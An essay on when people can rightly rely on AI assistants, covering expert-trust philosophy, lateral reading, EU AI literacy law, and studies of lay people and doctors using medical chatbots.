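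The distinction between instruments and authorities matters because people trust them on different grounds. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* observes that people trust a clock or a calculator because of its design and calibration, and that nobody thinks it has authority. The philosopher Duede argues that neither model fits AI, and that belief in its reliability needs its own justification. *Experts or Authorities?* denies that AI systems can have expertise, because expertise requires understanding, but allows that a person and a system they have properly mastered might together form an expert.

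Hardwig's own argument gives a reason for doubt. He held that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence, as when a patient trusts a doctor, who trusts the researchers who ran the trial. With AI, there may be no such person. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen notes that some AI systems compute so fast and in such complex ways that nobody can fully grasp how they reach their results, and argues that this challenges the usual account of trust among scientists. Testers have evidence of how often a system is right, and one could say the chain ends with them, but nobody in the chain need have examined the evidence for a particular answer.

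Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) argue in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* that medical AI isn't an epistemic authority. They say medicine's authority comes from its scientific method, which looks for causes, while medical AI finds accurate statistical correlations. They conclude that medical AI should remain a useful tool under the authority of medical practice.

A patient who wants the right diagnosis might reasonably not care how the system found it, if the diagnosis is a single case and the system's record is good enough. How the system reaches its diagnoses matters more when circumstances change. If one hospital uses a certain scanner for urgent cases, a system might learn to associate that scanner with illness, and it would then do badly at a hospital that uses the scanner for everyone. Users can decide how much to rely on AI without first settling whether it is an authority. Bell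 proposes modelling AI systems as human informants to answer particular questions, without claiming that they are human informants.

### What it takes to use a track record

Some philosophers doubt that Goldman's evidence works as he intended, even for human experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with him that laypeople shouldn't try to settle expert disputes themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably lead them to a justified judgment either. *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) accepts that people can gain knowledge from experts, but describes Goldman's criteria as "ways of extending our trust, not circumventing it". On that view, someone who relies on a published test is still trusting the people who ran it.

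Interpreting the test results also takes some skill. A third assistant that answered 98 of the 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other two would have a guessing rate of 100%. A user who chose by guessing rate alone would reject it, although it is better than both assistants in the table. And if all the questions were about obscure facts, the results may be a poor guide to how well an assistant advises on a contract. Recognizing these limits takes AI literacy but very little knowledge of contracts, so they are only a mild problem for the view.

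A user's own record of an assistant's answers has a worse flaw, because it includes only the mistakes that the user noticed. Someone who can't recognise errors in legal advice will remember the assistant as always right. Goldman's method depends on users later finding out whether the advice was correct, and often they don't find out, or find out too late. A badly worded will may cause no trouble until after its author has died. Results can also mislead. Most coughs go away by themselves, so a useless syrup will seem to work for most people who take it. Goldman recognised this problem and wrote that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones, but a single patient has no untreated patients for comparison.

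The most serious difficulty is that a track record is an average. Suppose an assistant is right about 95% of common conditions and 50% of rare ones, and 90% of the people who ask have a common condition. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%. That figure is correct for someone who knows nothing about which group they are in, but for people with a rare condition the assistant is wrong half the time. A novice usually can't tell which group they are in, and a published score won't show it, so users who rely on the score still need some of the subject knowledge it was supposed to replace.

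Evidence of reliability also doesn't improve a badly chosen question, such as the one about cough syrup. People can trust a surgeon without knowing surgery partly because the surgeon examines them and asks what she needs to know. To trust an assistant in the same way, they need evidence that it does this too, and a test of complete, well-written questions can't provide that evidence.

*Caveat usor* (2023) argues that people should remain vigilant when they trust an AI system, however well designed it is, because their judgment that it is trustworthy could always be mistaken. That is sensible, but a novice needs to know what to watch for, which Lange tries to specify with four conditions.

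Novices can make less use of these warning signs than it first seems. To tell whether a question lies outside a system's field, the user has to know what the field is and what kind of question they have, and the patient with the cough didn't know that. Recurring errors are easier to learn about, because journalists and testers report them. A user can also look for disagreement by asking another source, but then has to judge whether that source is comparably reliable and independent.

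Users can best supply reasons that the system didn't consider, since they know their own circumstances, but they have to recognise a fact as a reason. The woman with the mole knew that it had grown. If she had not also known that growth can be a warning sign, the total evidence view would have required her to defer, just as preemption did. The two views have nearly the same implications for a complete novice, but they differ as soon as the person knows a little about the subject.

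Lange thought in 2025 that few AI systems met the requirements for an epistemic authority, which were sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on their reliability, and a way for users to notice when they shouldn't defer. Systems that read medical images came close because they do one well-defined job, have gone through clinical trials, and work alongside clinicians who can question an odd result. Better models make the accuracy requirement easier to meet, but a general assistant answers questions about moles, wills and films in the same window, and nothing shows users where its tested abilities end.

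## The case for general skills and for help from the assistant

Nobody can study every subject they might ask an assistant about, and a test score is little help in judging the answer to an unusual question. Some teachers therefore hope that general skills will help: AI literacy, the habit of checking claims against independent sources, and a sense of when one is unsure. Researchers who design explanations for AI systems hope instead that the assistant can supply what the user lacks.

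### Lateral reading

The best-known of these general skills comes from research on websites. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians, ten professional fact checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students judge live sites on social and political issues. In one task, participants compared an article on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics with one from the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The College, which broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has perhaps 200 to 500 members.

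Every fact checker considered the Academy more reliable than the College. Historians often thought both were reliable, and most students preferred the College. Wineburg and McGrew also scored people's conclusions about the College's site on a scale from 0 to 2. Fact checkers averaged 2, historians 0.7 and students 0.16.

The historians and students mostly stayed on the site, where an official-looking logo and domain name often misled them. The fact checkers left almost at once. One spent eight seconds on the College's page before he typed its name into Google and opened the Wikipedia entry. There he read that the College was a socially conservative group founded in protest at the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples. He came back to the article after a minute and twenty seconds. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the reader opens new tabs along the top of the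 browser instead of reading down the page.

He needed no knowledge of paediatrics to do this, which is why the study appeals to people who think general skills are enough. But the groups studied were small, and because fact checkers do this professionally, they probably also knew more about American advocacy groups and which sources to trust about them. Other people can still learn the method. *Lateral reading* (2021), a study of an online college course, cites earlier projects in which school pupils and college students became better at evaluating web content after in-person lessons.

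### Checking an AI answer

Teachers now apply the method to chatbots, as in Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, a Stanford lesson plan. An AI answer has no single publisher to look up, so the reader has to check its claims one at a time:

1. Pick out the claim that the decision depends on.
2. Leave the conversation and find where the claim comes from.
3. See what independent sources say about that origin and about the claim.
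4. Return to the answer and compare.

Mike Caulfield, who developed SIFT, a popular routine for checking web claims, works through a case in *SIFT for AI*. His students ask an AI search tool about a story suggesting that eating chocolate improves memory. Before reading the answer, they follow its link to a news site, and from there a second link to the research article. The article is recent and appeared in a journal, but its highlights mention flavanols, which are compounds in cocoa, rather than chocolate.

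In two clicks, someone who knows no neuroscience has found a difference between the study and the story. The students then ask the assistant for a table of evidence and rebuttals. According to one row, the bitter taste of the flavanol dose may have caused some of the effect, in which case sweetened chocolate might not work. Another row lists a longer study in which older adults took supplements. The students can look up both points outside the chat.

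The woman with the dry cough could check an answer about her tablets just as quickly by looking for "cough" in the leaflet that came with them. But neither lateral reading nor a good track record improves a badly chosen question, such as the one about cough syrup.

### Understanding what one finds

The main objection is that checking a source still requires understanding it. Caulfield's students had to notice that a supplement isn't a chocolate bar, and then weigh studies of mice against brain scans. He admits that students at this stage don't fully know what they are talking about. Some subject knowledge helps even with Wikipedia, where lateral readers often go first. Wineburg and McGrew cite a study by Lucassen and Schraagen in which people who knew more about cars were better at detecting errors in Wikipedia articles.

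Caulfield concedes part of this, since someone who reads that a lobbying firm runs a research site has to know what a lobbyist is. He replies that people learn such things by checking, and reports that many of his students came to know a lot about the media although nobody had explicitly taught it to them. This is a teacher's impression, but it is plausible. It also suggests that the skill works partly because it builds knowledge, which fits the view that people need subject knowledge.

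A stronger reply is that judging a source takes less knowledge than judging a claim, and the knowledge is easier to reuse. Someone who has learned what the American Academy of Pediatrics is can use that for questions about vaccines and sleep as well as bullying. On this view, lateral reading is a quick way to collect the evidence about experts that Goldman described. It works best where a recognised body has published an answer. A woman asking about her own cough would still have to connect the general facts to her case, because no such body has published anything about it.

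Users can't check everything, so they also have to decide when to check. If they wait until they feel unsure, they will miss the errors that don't surprise them. Caulfield suggests checking further when the stakes are high, when one plans to share a claim, or when it arouses strong emotion. The first two criteria are useful because users can apply them even when they don't suspect an error.

### AI literacy in European law

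The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes a version of this view. Article 4 concerns the AI literacy of people who work with AI systems. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

The AI Act's literacy duty falls on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. From February 2025, they had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating the systems for them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together.

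The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened the AI literacy duty, with effect from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. One reason lawmakers gave was the burden on companies, particularly small ones, though they still called AI literacy a strategic priority.

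The Act requires more of people who oversee high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Cabral (2025) stresses that this requirement is separate from the general duty in Article 4. *Article 14* (European Commission, consolidated text) requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority". After the 2026 amendment, both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

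None of these provisions explicitly requires an overseer to know the subject. *Recital 91* on ai-act-law.eu, part of the Act's preamble, describes competence as "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". Regulators could still read subject knowledge into "competence", and it is hard to see how anyone could correctly interpret a diagnostic system's output without knowing some medicine. So AI literacy is the most prominent requirement in the law, but it isn't sufficient. The law also does little for the woman with the cough, because its literacy duty covers people who use AI on an organisation's behalf, and she is using a chatbot at home.

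### Why checking can be easier than finding

The case for help from the assistant is that people can often check an answer they could never have found themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way from the entrance to the exit, a person must either solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI also draws the route, the person only has to follow it and check that it doesn't cross a wall.

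Computer scientists know many problems of this kind. One is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

Fok and Weld also show how much checking is worth. Avery and Blake have to sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time without help and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but it gives explanations that let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. They accept those answers and work out the rest themselves. For anyone who can check this well,

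accuracy of the pair = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × person's accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong

Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, and Blake reaches 55%, so even a very poor AI helps them a little. If the assistant is right 80% of the time and the person 60% of the time, together they would reach 92%. The 92% is probably optimistic, because the assistant is likely to make its mistakes on harder questions. Someone who could check answers but never find one themselves would stay at 80%, though they would know which questions to take to an expert.

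All of this depends on the answer being easy to check, and many answers are not. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a source the reader trusts, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. But in Fok and Weld's example, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, when the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words are in the review, but the reader can't tell from them that the answer is wrong. To find out, they have to read the whole review, which is the work the AI was meant to save them.

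Some answers are impossible to check in advance. If an AI predicts that a prisoner will commit another crime, nobody can confirm it from an explanation, because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Fok and Weld think most decisions don't allow easy checking, whatever the explanation. In the experiments they reviewed, people and AI together clearly did better than either alone only when people could check the explanations.

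Even in the maze example, a valid route proves that there is a way out, but a route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them is little help. Fok and Weld suggest that the AI should then show the shortest route to each exit, though the person would still have to trust that there were no shorter ones.

Contracts work much the same way. If a tenant asks whether she can end her lease early, the assistant can quote the clause that lets her, and she can read it to check the answer. If she asks whether the lease contains anything she should worry about, the assistant may find nothing. To check that answer, she would have to read the whole lease and know which terms should worry her.

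### What the assistant can supply

Some kinds of help from an assistant are easier to check than others. A user can check a background fact, such as Alicia Vikander's nationality, with one search. Checking a source takes longer, but the user can at least see whether it exists and supports the claim.

Reasons for and against an answer can reveal considerations that a novice would not have thought of. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield describes giving Google's AI Mode a post that blamed Bowlero, an American bowling company, for the decline of bowling leagues. He skipped the first reply and asked for the evidence for and against. The second reply included a claim that a centre can earn about $60,000 from casual play on one busy Saturday, while a league brings in about $50,000 over 36 weeks. That is a good reason for a company to neglect leagues,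 and few people outside the business would know to ask about it. But many of the reply's sources were Reddit posts, and Caulfield says he would trace the figure before relying on it.

Fok and Weld discuss a similar design, in which an AI presents evidence on several options and recommends none of them. This may keep people from fixing on the first answer they see, but it takes more time and effort. An AI's reasons can also mislead users, who may accept a wrong answer because the reason is believable or reject a right one because the reason is bad.

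Stated uncertainty is harder to check, because the user sees only the assistant's own estimate. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) reports that researchers at OpenAI found that a chatbot got the same training score for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer, so guessing could only raise its score. Developers can change the scoring, but users can't tell from a confident answer whether they have.

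The assistant can also ask questions. If it asks the woman with the cough whether she has started any new medicines, she can answer without knowing why that matters. Of the kinds of help discussed here, only this one can fix a user's badly chosen question before the assistant answers it.

### Asking the source about itself

The main objection to this help is that it comes from the source under question. A user who doubts an assistant's answer and asks it for reasons is relying on it a second time. Teachers of lateral reading make the same point about websites. saskoer.ca's *What reading laterally means* warns that if a site is untrustworthy, its account of itself probably is too. Asking a chatbot whether its last answer was right is a little like trusting the "About Us" page of the American College of Pediatricians, which promised policy based on "the best available research".

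A second reply from the same assistant may be better than the first. *Is the LLM response wrong* (Willison, 2025) discusses Caulfield's example of a photo supposedly showing Shirley Slade, an American pilot in the Second World War. AI Mode usually handled this misinformation correctly but sometimes accepted it as true. When Caulfield asked for the evidence for and against the photo being real, the reply first described compelling evidence on both sides, then firmly concluded that the photo was a fake. That was an improvement, but a user who gets two different answers still has to decide which to believe.

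The best reply to the objection is Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation can help with a single decision even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached its answer, as long as the person can use it to check the answer. For example, a person can check a route out of a maze by tracing it, even if a liar drew it. The objection is therefore weak where users can check the help themselves, as with a quoted clause or a link to a leaflet. It is much stronger for a confidence estimate, which users mostly have to take on trust. Caulfield's advice is consistent with this, since he wants students to eventually ground claims in sources outside the chatbot. He thinks novices couldn't come up with the most important questions about a study, but can investigate them once the assistant has raised them.

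Users do need some knowledge to investigate an AI's recommendations. Fok and Weld borrow a condition from research on how groups solve problems. Members who can't find the solution must know enough to recognise it when someone shows it to them. For a maze, that means knowing that the route can't cross a wall. For a prostate scan, it means knowing where the prostate is and what a tumour looks like. The assistant can explain these things, but the user then has to check that explanation too.

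Omissions are a bigger problem for this reply. A user can check every fact an assistant provides and find them all correct, but the fact that matters may be missing, as it was from the passage about Vikander's film. Asking for reasons against the answer may reveal the missing fact, or the assistant may uncover it by asking a good question. But an assistant that has not connected the patient's cough with the tablets may not ask about the tablets, and the patient is unlikely to notice that it didn't.

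## Can an assistant help someone who knows little about the subject?

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 UK adults faced much the same task as the woman with the cough, but with invented symptoms. In the summer and autumn of 2024, each participant read one or two descriptions of an illness, written as if it were their own, and said what kind of care they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) at least once. A control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

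The ten scenarios ranged from a cold to a bleed around the brain. Three doctors revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each scenario included details irrelevant to the illness, as a real person's account would. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider. Participants got the care question right if they chose the level the first three doctors had agreed on, and the conditions question right if they named at least one condition on the other four's combined list.

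When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using those models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. Using a chatbot made no detectable difference to how often people chose the right level of care. Chatbot users did so less than 44.2% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing. In every group, people tended to choose too little care rather than too much.

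The scoring probably makes the models look a little better than they are. It didn't penalize wrong conditions, so a longer list had a better chance of a match. People using a chatbot named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition may well name more.

The study found that these chatbots were no better than the sources people already had for deciding where to go, and worse for working out what might be wrong. It doesn't show that a chatbot is worse than no help, because the control group used those other sources.

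### Where the knowledge went missing

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions that the models had mentioned, which shows roughly where things went wrong.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

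On average, the score fell by about 26 points between the model alone and the model in conversation. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer.

Part of the 26-point fall came from what users left out, which fits the old argument about knowing what to ask. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several users also asked mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

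The models also made mistakes. Two of them gave too much weight to a single term in the user's message that was not central to the case, in one instance "Saudi Arabia". Another recommended calling part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. In the worst example, two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither user could have known that a small difference in wording might change the advice so much.

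Some of the fall may also be due to what people asked for. The researchers asked the models directly to name conditions, but a user who only wants to know whether to go to hospital may get an answer that names none.

The larger fall came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models mentioned one in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users went on to name one, so at most about half of those conversations led to a correct answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that users finally named. The users' judgement therefore improved on a random pick from the models' suggestions by less than five percentage points.

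Of the three models, Command R+ did worst when tested alone and most often mentioned relevant conditions in conversation, yet its users named the fewest. The differences between models are small enough that chance may explain them, but they provide no evidence that users easily gain a model's knowledge.

The University of Oxford (2026), where most of the team worked, described this as a "two-way communication breakdown". It added that replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, which made the best course hard to identify. Telling them apart takes subject knowledge that most users lacked. When the researchers asked people to justify their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But a few users did better. Some steered the conversation away from a model's mistakes, and one seems to have withheld a symptom on purpose to test whether the model's suggestions fitted it.

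Medical knowledge might not have solved the problem. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. Evidently, people who know a lot about medicine can also fail to use a good answer.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from a standard set based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%. But in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Overall, the exam scores were largely unrelated to how well users did.

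A patient has to decide which facts to give the model and then what to do with its reply. Exam questions don't test either step, because they supply the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, and the test ends when the model picks one.

Simulated patients performed differently from real participants, although testing with them seems closer to real use. In these tests, one language model plays a patient and talks to another, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it the scenarios and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. They were also oddly uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The simulated patients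 and the real participants also did well at naming conditions in different scenarios.

A likely reason is that a model told to act as if it has no medical knowledge still has it. It can describe symptoms in plain words and still include the one that matters, or recognise the right condition in a list of three. It also doesn't get bored or forget details. Simulations of this kind leave out most of the ways people lose information.

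### How far the result carries

The participants weren't ill and were paid only £2.25 each, so they had little reason to persist with a confusing conversation. Someone with real chest pain would try harder and could answer questions that no written scenario covers, such as whether it hurts more to breathe in. But they might also be frightened, and they would have no written account of their symptoms to consult. It is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. The scenarios mostly covered familiar illnesses, for which a search engine works well. A chatbot might be more useful for a rare one.

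A more obvious limit is that all three models are now far out of date. Current models have much more medical knowledge. But the old ones already identified a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole case, so more knowledge could not have improved that figure by much. Newer models would have to help by choosing the level of care more accurately, responding more consistently, getting more information from users, and explaining more to them.

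In early 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI had launched that January. Across 960 replies to cases written by doctors, the tool recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies. No users took part, so poorly worded questions from users can't explain the errors. *CARE-Bench (2026)*, a set of tests for chatbots that advise patients, reports that the tool also recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home. This tool has also had successors, and the figures may not hold for them.

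### Assistants that ask first

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied how people used chatbots for their own health questions and found that the chatbots mostly did not ask. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash asked no questions in 90% of its first replies. The team, also from Google, trained a version to ask for details, and 130 people tried both without knowing which was which. They found the version trained to ask for details to be more helpful and better suited to their situation, though they were no more likely to say they would choose it next time.

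But people don't always answer an assistant's questions. In an early round of interviews, one version asked questions before giving its answer, and all ten participants replied. In the next round, the questions were mixed into long answers, and only one person in ten replied to them directly. One man thought they were rhetorical questions for him to think about on his own. The woman with the cough might read "Have you started any new medicines?" the same way if it came at the end of a page about cough syrup.

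These studies measured satisfaction. The best evidence on accuracy comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which offered a chatbot to users of the Fitbit health app. The study randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot would. The other four interviewed the user, either with the standard questions that doctors learn or with questions the model chose. All five then listed possible diagnoses.

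The chatbot versions that interviewed people were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that didn't. Standard questions worked about as well as ones the model generated. The chatbot's lists of possible diagnoses were more likely to include the one the person's clinician had given than lists made by doctors who read the same conversations. The doctors couldn't ask their own questions, so this isn't a fair comparison between a chatbot and a consultation. Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis, and some had received it before using the chatbot, which may have shaped how they described their symptoms.

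This is good evidence that an assistant can make up for what users don't know to mention. But the trial counted a chatbot as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top five, and it did not test what people took from the list. Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Oxford study largely to the incomplete or inaccurate information that people gave the models. However, the larger fall in that study came after the models had mentioned a relevant condition, which suggests that this information was not the main problem. If people struggle to choose between two suggestions, they are unlikely to find it easier to choose among five.

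The same doubt applies to an impressive result from a Boston clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro that interviewed 100 patients shortly before an urgent appointment. The system's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. But clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, a doctor watched every conversation and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards, and each patient then saw another clinician. The study had no comparison group. It shows that a recent system can take a history from a real patient, but it did not test what patients would have done with the list alone.

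### People who did gain

Clearer advice seems to help people with little medical knowledge. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people in Germany a case that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. None of the participants were medical professionals. They chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that assesses symptoms through structured questions, and chose again.

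The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so users could not have made the advice worse by leaving out symptoms. Much of the difference came from cases that people could safely treat at home. In these cases, the share of correct choices rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada and fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT.

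Interviews with 24 other people suggest one reason. Some became less certain when the advice contradicted them or listed many possible illnesses, so they decided to see a doctor quickly. One participant had felt sure the problem wasn't urgent until ChatGPT began its reply with the worst possibilities. Participants liked that Ada stated how many people out of ten or a hundred with such symptoms had each condition.

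Ada was among the best apps of its kind, and the user would have to know that. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that such apps chose the right level of care from 11.5% to 90.0% of the time. Laypeople on their own were right 47.3% to 62.4% of the time, so a bad app could easily make them worse off.

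Some of the gains have been found outside the laboratory. Cheng (2026), on the website *2 Minute Medicine*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that examined both the care patients intended to seek and the care they sought. Patients who used an AI symptom assessment were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately.

A chatbot can also help a patient talk to a doctor, so the patient doesn't have to judge its suggestions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China. About 15% of them had no more than primary schooling. Those who used the chatbot spent about three and a half minutes answering its questions, and the specialist received a report before seeing them. Consultations were 28.7% shorter than without the chatbot, and patients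 rated communication as easier, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44. Consultations were shorter at every level of education. Patients benefited without having to diagnose themselves, though the trial doesn't show that they understood their illness better.

Lessons in using a chatbot may help as well. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,113 people across 11 Chinese provinces. Half of them received videos of up to 30 seconds on topics such as how to start and end a conversation. Judging from their conversations with the chatbot, those who received the videos scored higher on awareness of their own health needs (2.95 compared with 2.34). The benefit was about twice as large for people aged 40 and over as for younger people. This supports the view that AI literacy matters, since the lessons were about the chatbot rather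 than medicine. But everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either group did better than they would have without one.

People who already know part of a subject can gain a great deal from an assistant. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time and those without one 32.4%. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model diagnosed it correctly and none of the others did. A few years of medical school might explain why this result differs from the Oxford one. That possibility is worth testing, since the tasks and comparison groups in the two studies differed too much to settle it.

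### What would settle the question

None of these trials repeats the Oxford comparison with a current model, so nobody can yet say that the gap has closed. Interviewing users appears to recover much of the information they would otherwise leave out. It is much less clear whether they can now use what the assistant tells them. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, notes that the experiments it reviewed on trust in chatbot advice mostly measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

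A better trial would recruit people with new symptoms and first test what they know about medicine. It would record what they plan to do, then randomly assign them to use their usual sources, an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that interviews them, or a chatbot that interviews them and ends with a single clear recommendation. Researchers would check what each person told the assistant, whether it named the right condition, what the person remembered a day later and what care they sought. Doctors would then examine everyone, including those who had decided to stay at home, because otherwise the trial would miss the worst mistakes.

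If the people who knew least did as well with the interviewing assistant as those who knew more, that would be strong evidence that an assistant can make up for what its users don't know. If they told it everything and still chose badly, better questions would not be enough. Comparing the two interviewing versions would show how much a clear recommendation helps. Clear recommendations also carry a risk, because people will follow them more easily even when they are wrong. Emergencies would still need written scenarios, because no researcher could stand by while someone with a bleed around the brain followed advice to lie down in a dark room.

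## Does subject knowledge help people catch AI errors?

People in the Oxford study were poor at telling a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. If that was because they knew too little medicine, people who know more should do better when an AI is wrong.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In the other, 153 primary care doctors typed in their three most likely diagnoses for each photograph, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. Everyone judged 12 photographs, both with and without an AI's answer.

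### What happened to lay people

The lay participants began with a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, such as an asymmetrical shape or an irregular border. The AI was right about ten of each person's twelve photographs. People were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% of the time with the AI, though they could have reached 83.3% by always copying it. Nearly all the improvement came from harmless moles, and people recognised melanomas hardly any more often with the AI than without it.

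Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others got the answer with a heat map of the areas that influenced it, with similar photographs, or with a written explanation from a language model.

| What came with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
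| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. These formats seem to have made people follow the AI more rather than judge it better. The gap between the two columns was significantly wider for written explanations than for the bare answer, but the difference was not significant in either column alone.

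Written explanations still gave the best results on average, because this AI was usually right. Compared with the AI's answer alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people always responded this way, written explanations would raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5)).

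These explanations were unlikely to expose an error, because a separate image classifier made the diagnoses and the researchers instructed GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, to justify each one, including the wrong ones. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, so the little they knew gave them a reason to believe the wrong diagnosis. Explanations may do less harm when an assistant makes its own diagnosis, because it might indicate some uncertainty in such a case.

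### What happened to doctors

The AI the doctors used was right about 79% of the time. Doctors ranked the correct disease first in 11.5% of cases when working alone and in about 33% with the AI. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by about two percentage points at most, regardless of which explanation they saw.

Written explanations raised doctors' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the AI's answer alone, although this difference may be due to chance. But the confidence of doctors who read the explanations matched their accuracy more closely. When the AI was wrong, written explanations made lay people's confidence match their accuracy less closely.

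In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that Xu thinks doctors and lay people used the AI differently. A doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's answer against it, so a bad explanation stands out, while a lay person uses the same explanation to form an opinion. This resembles the argument about expectation and surprise, in which a pharmacist questions a dose because she expected a different one.

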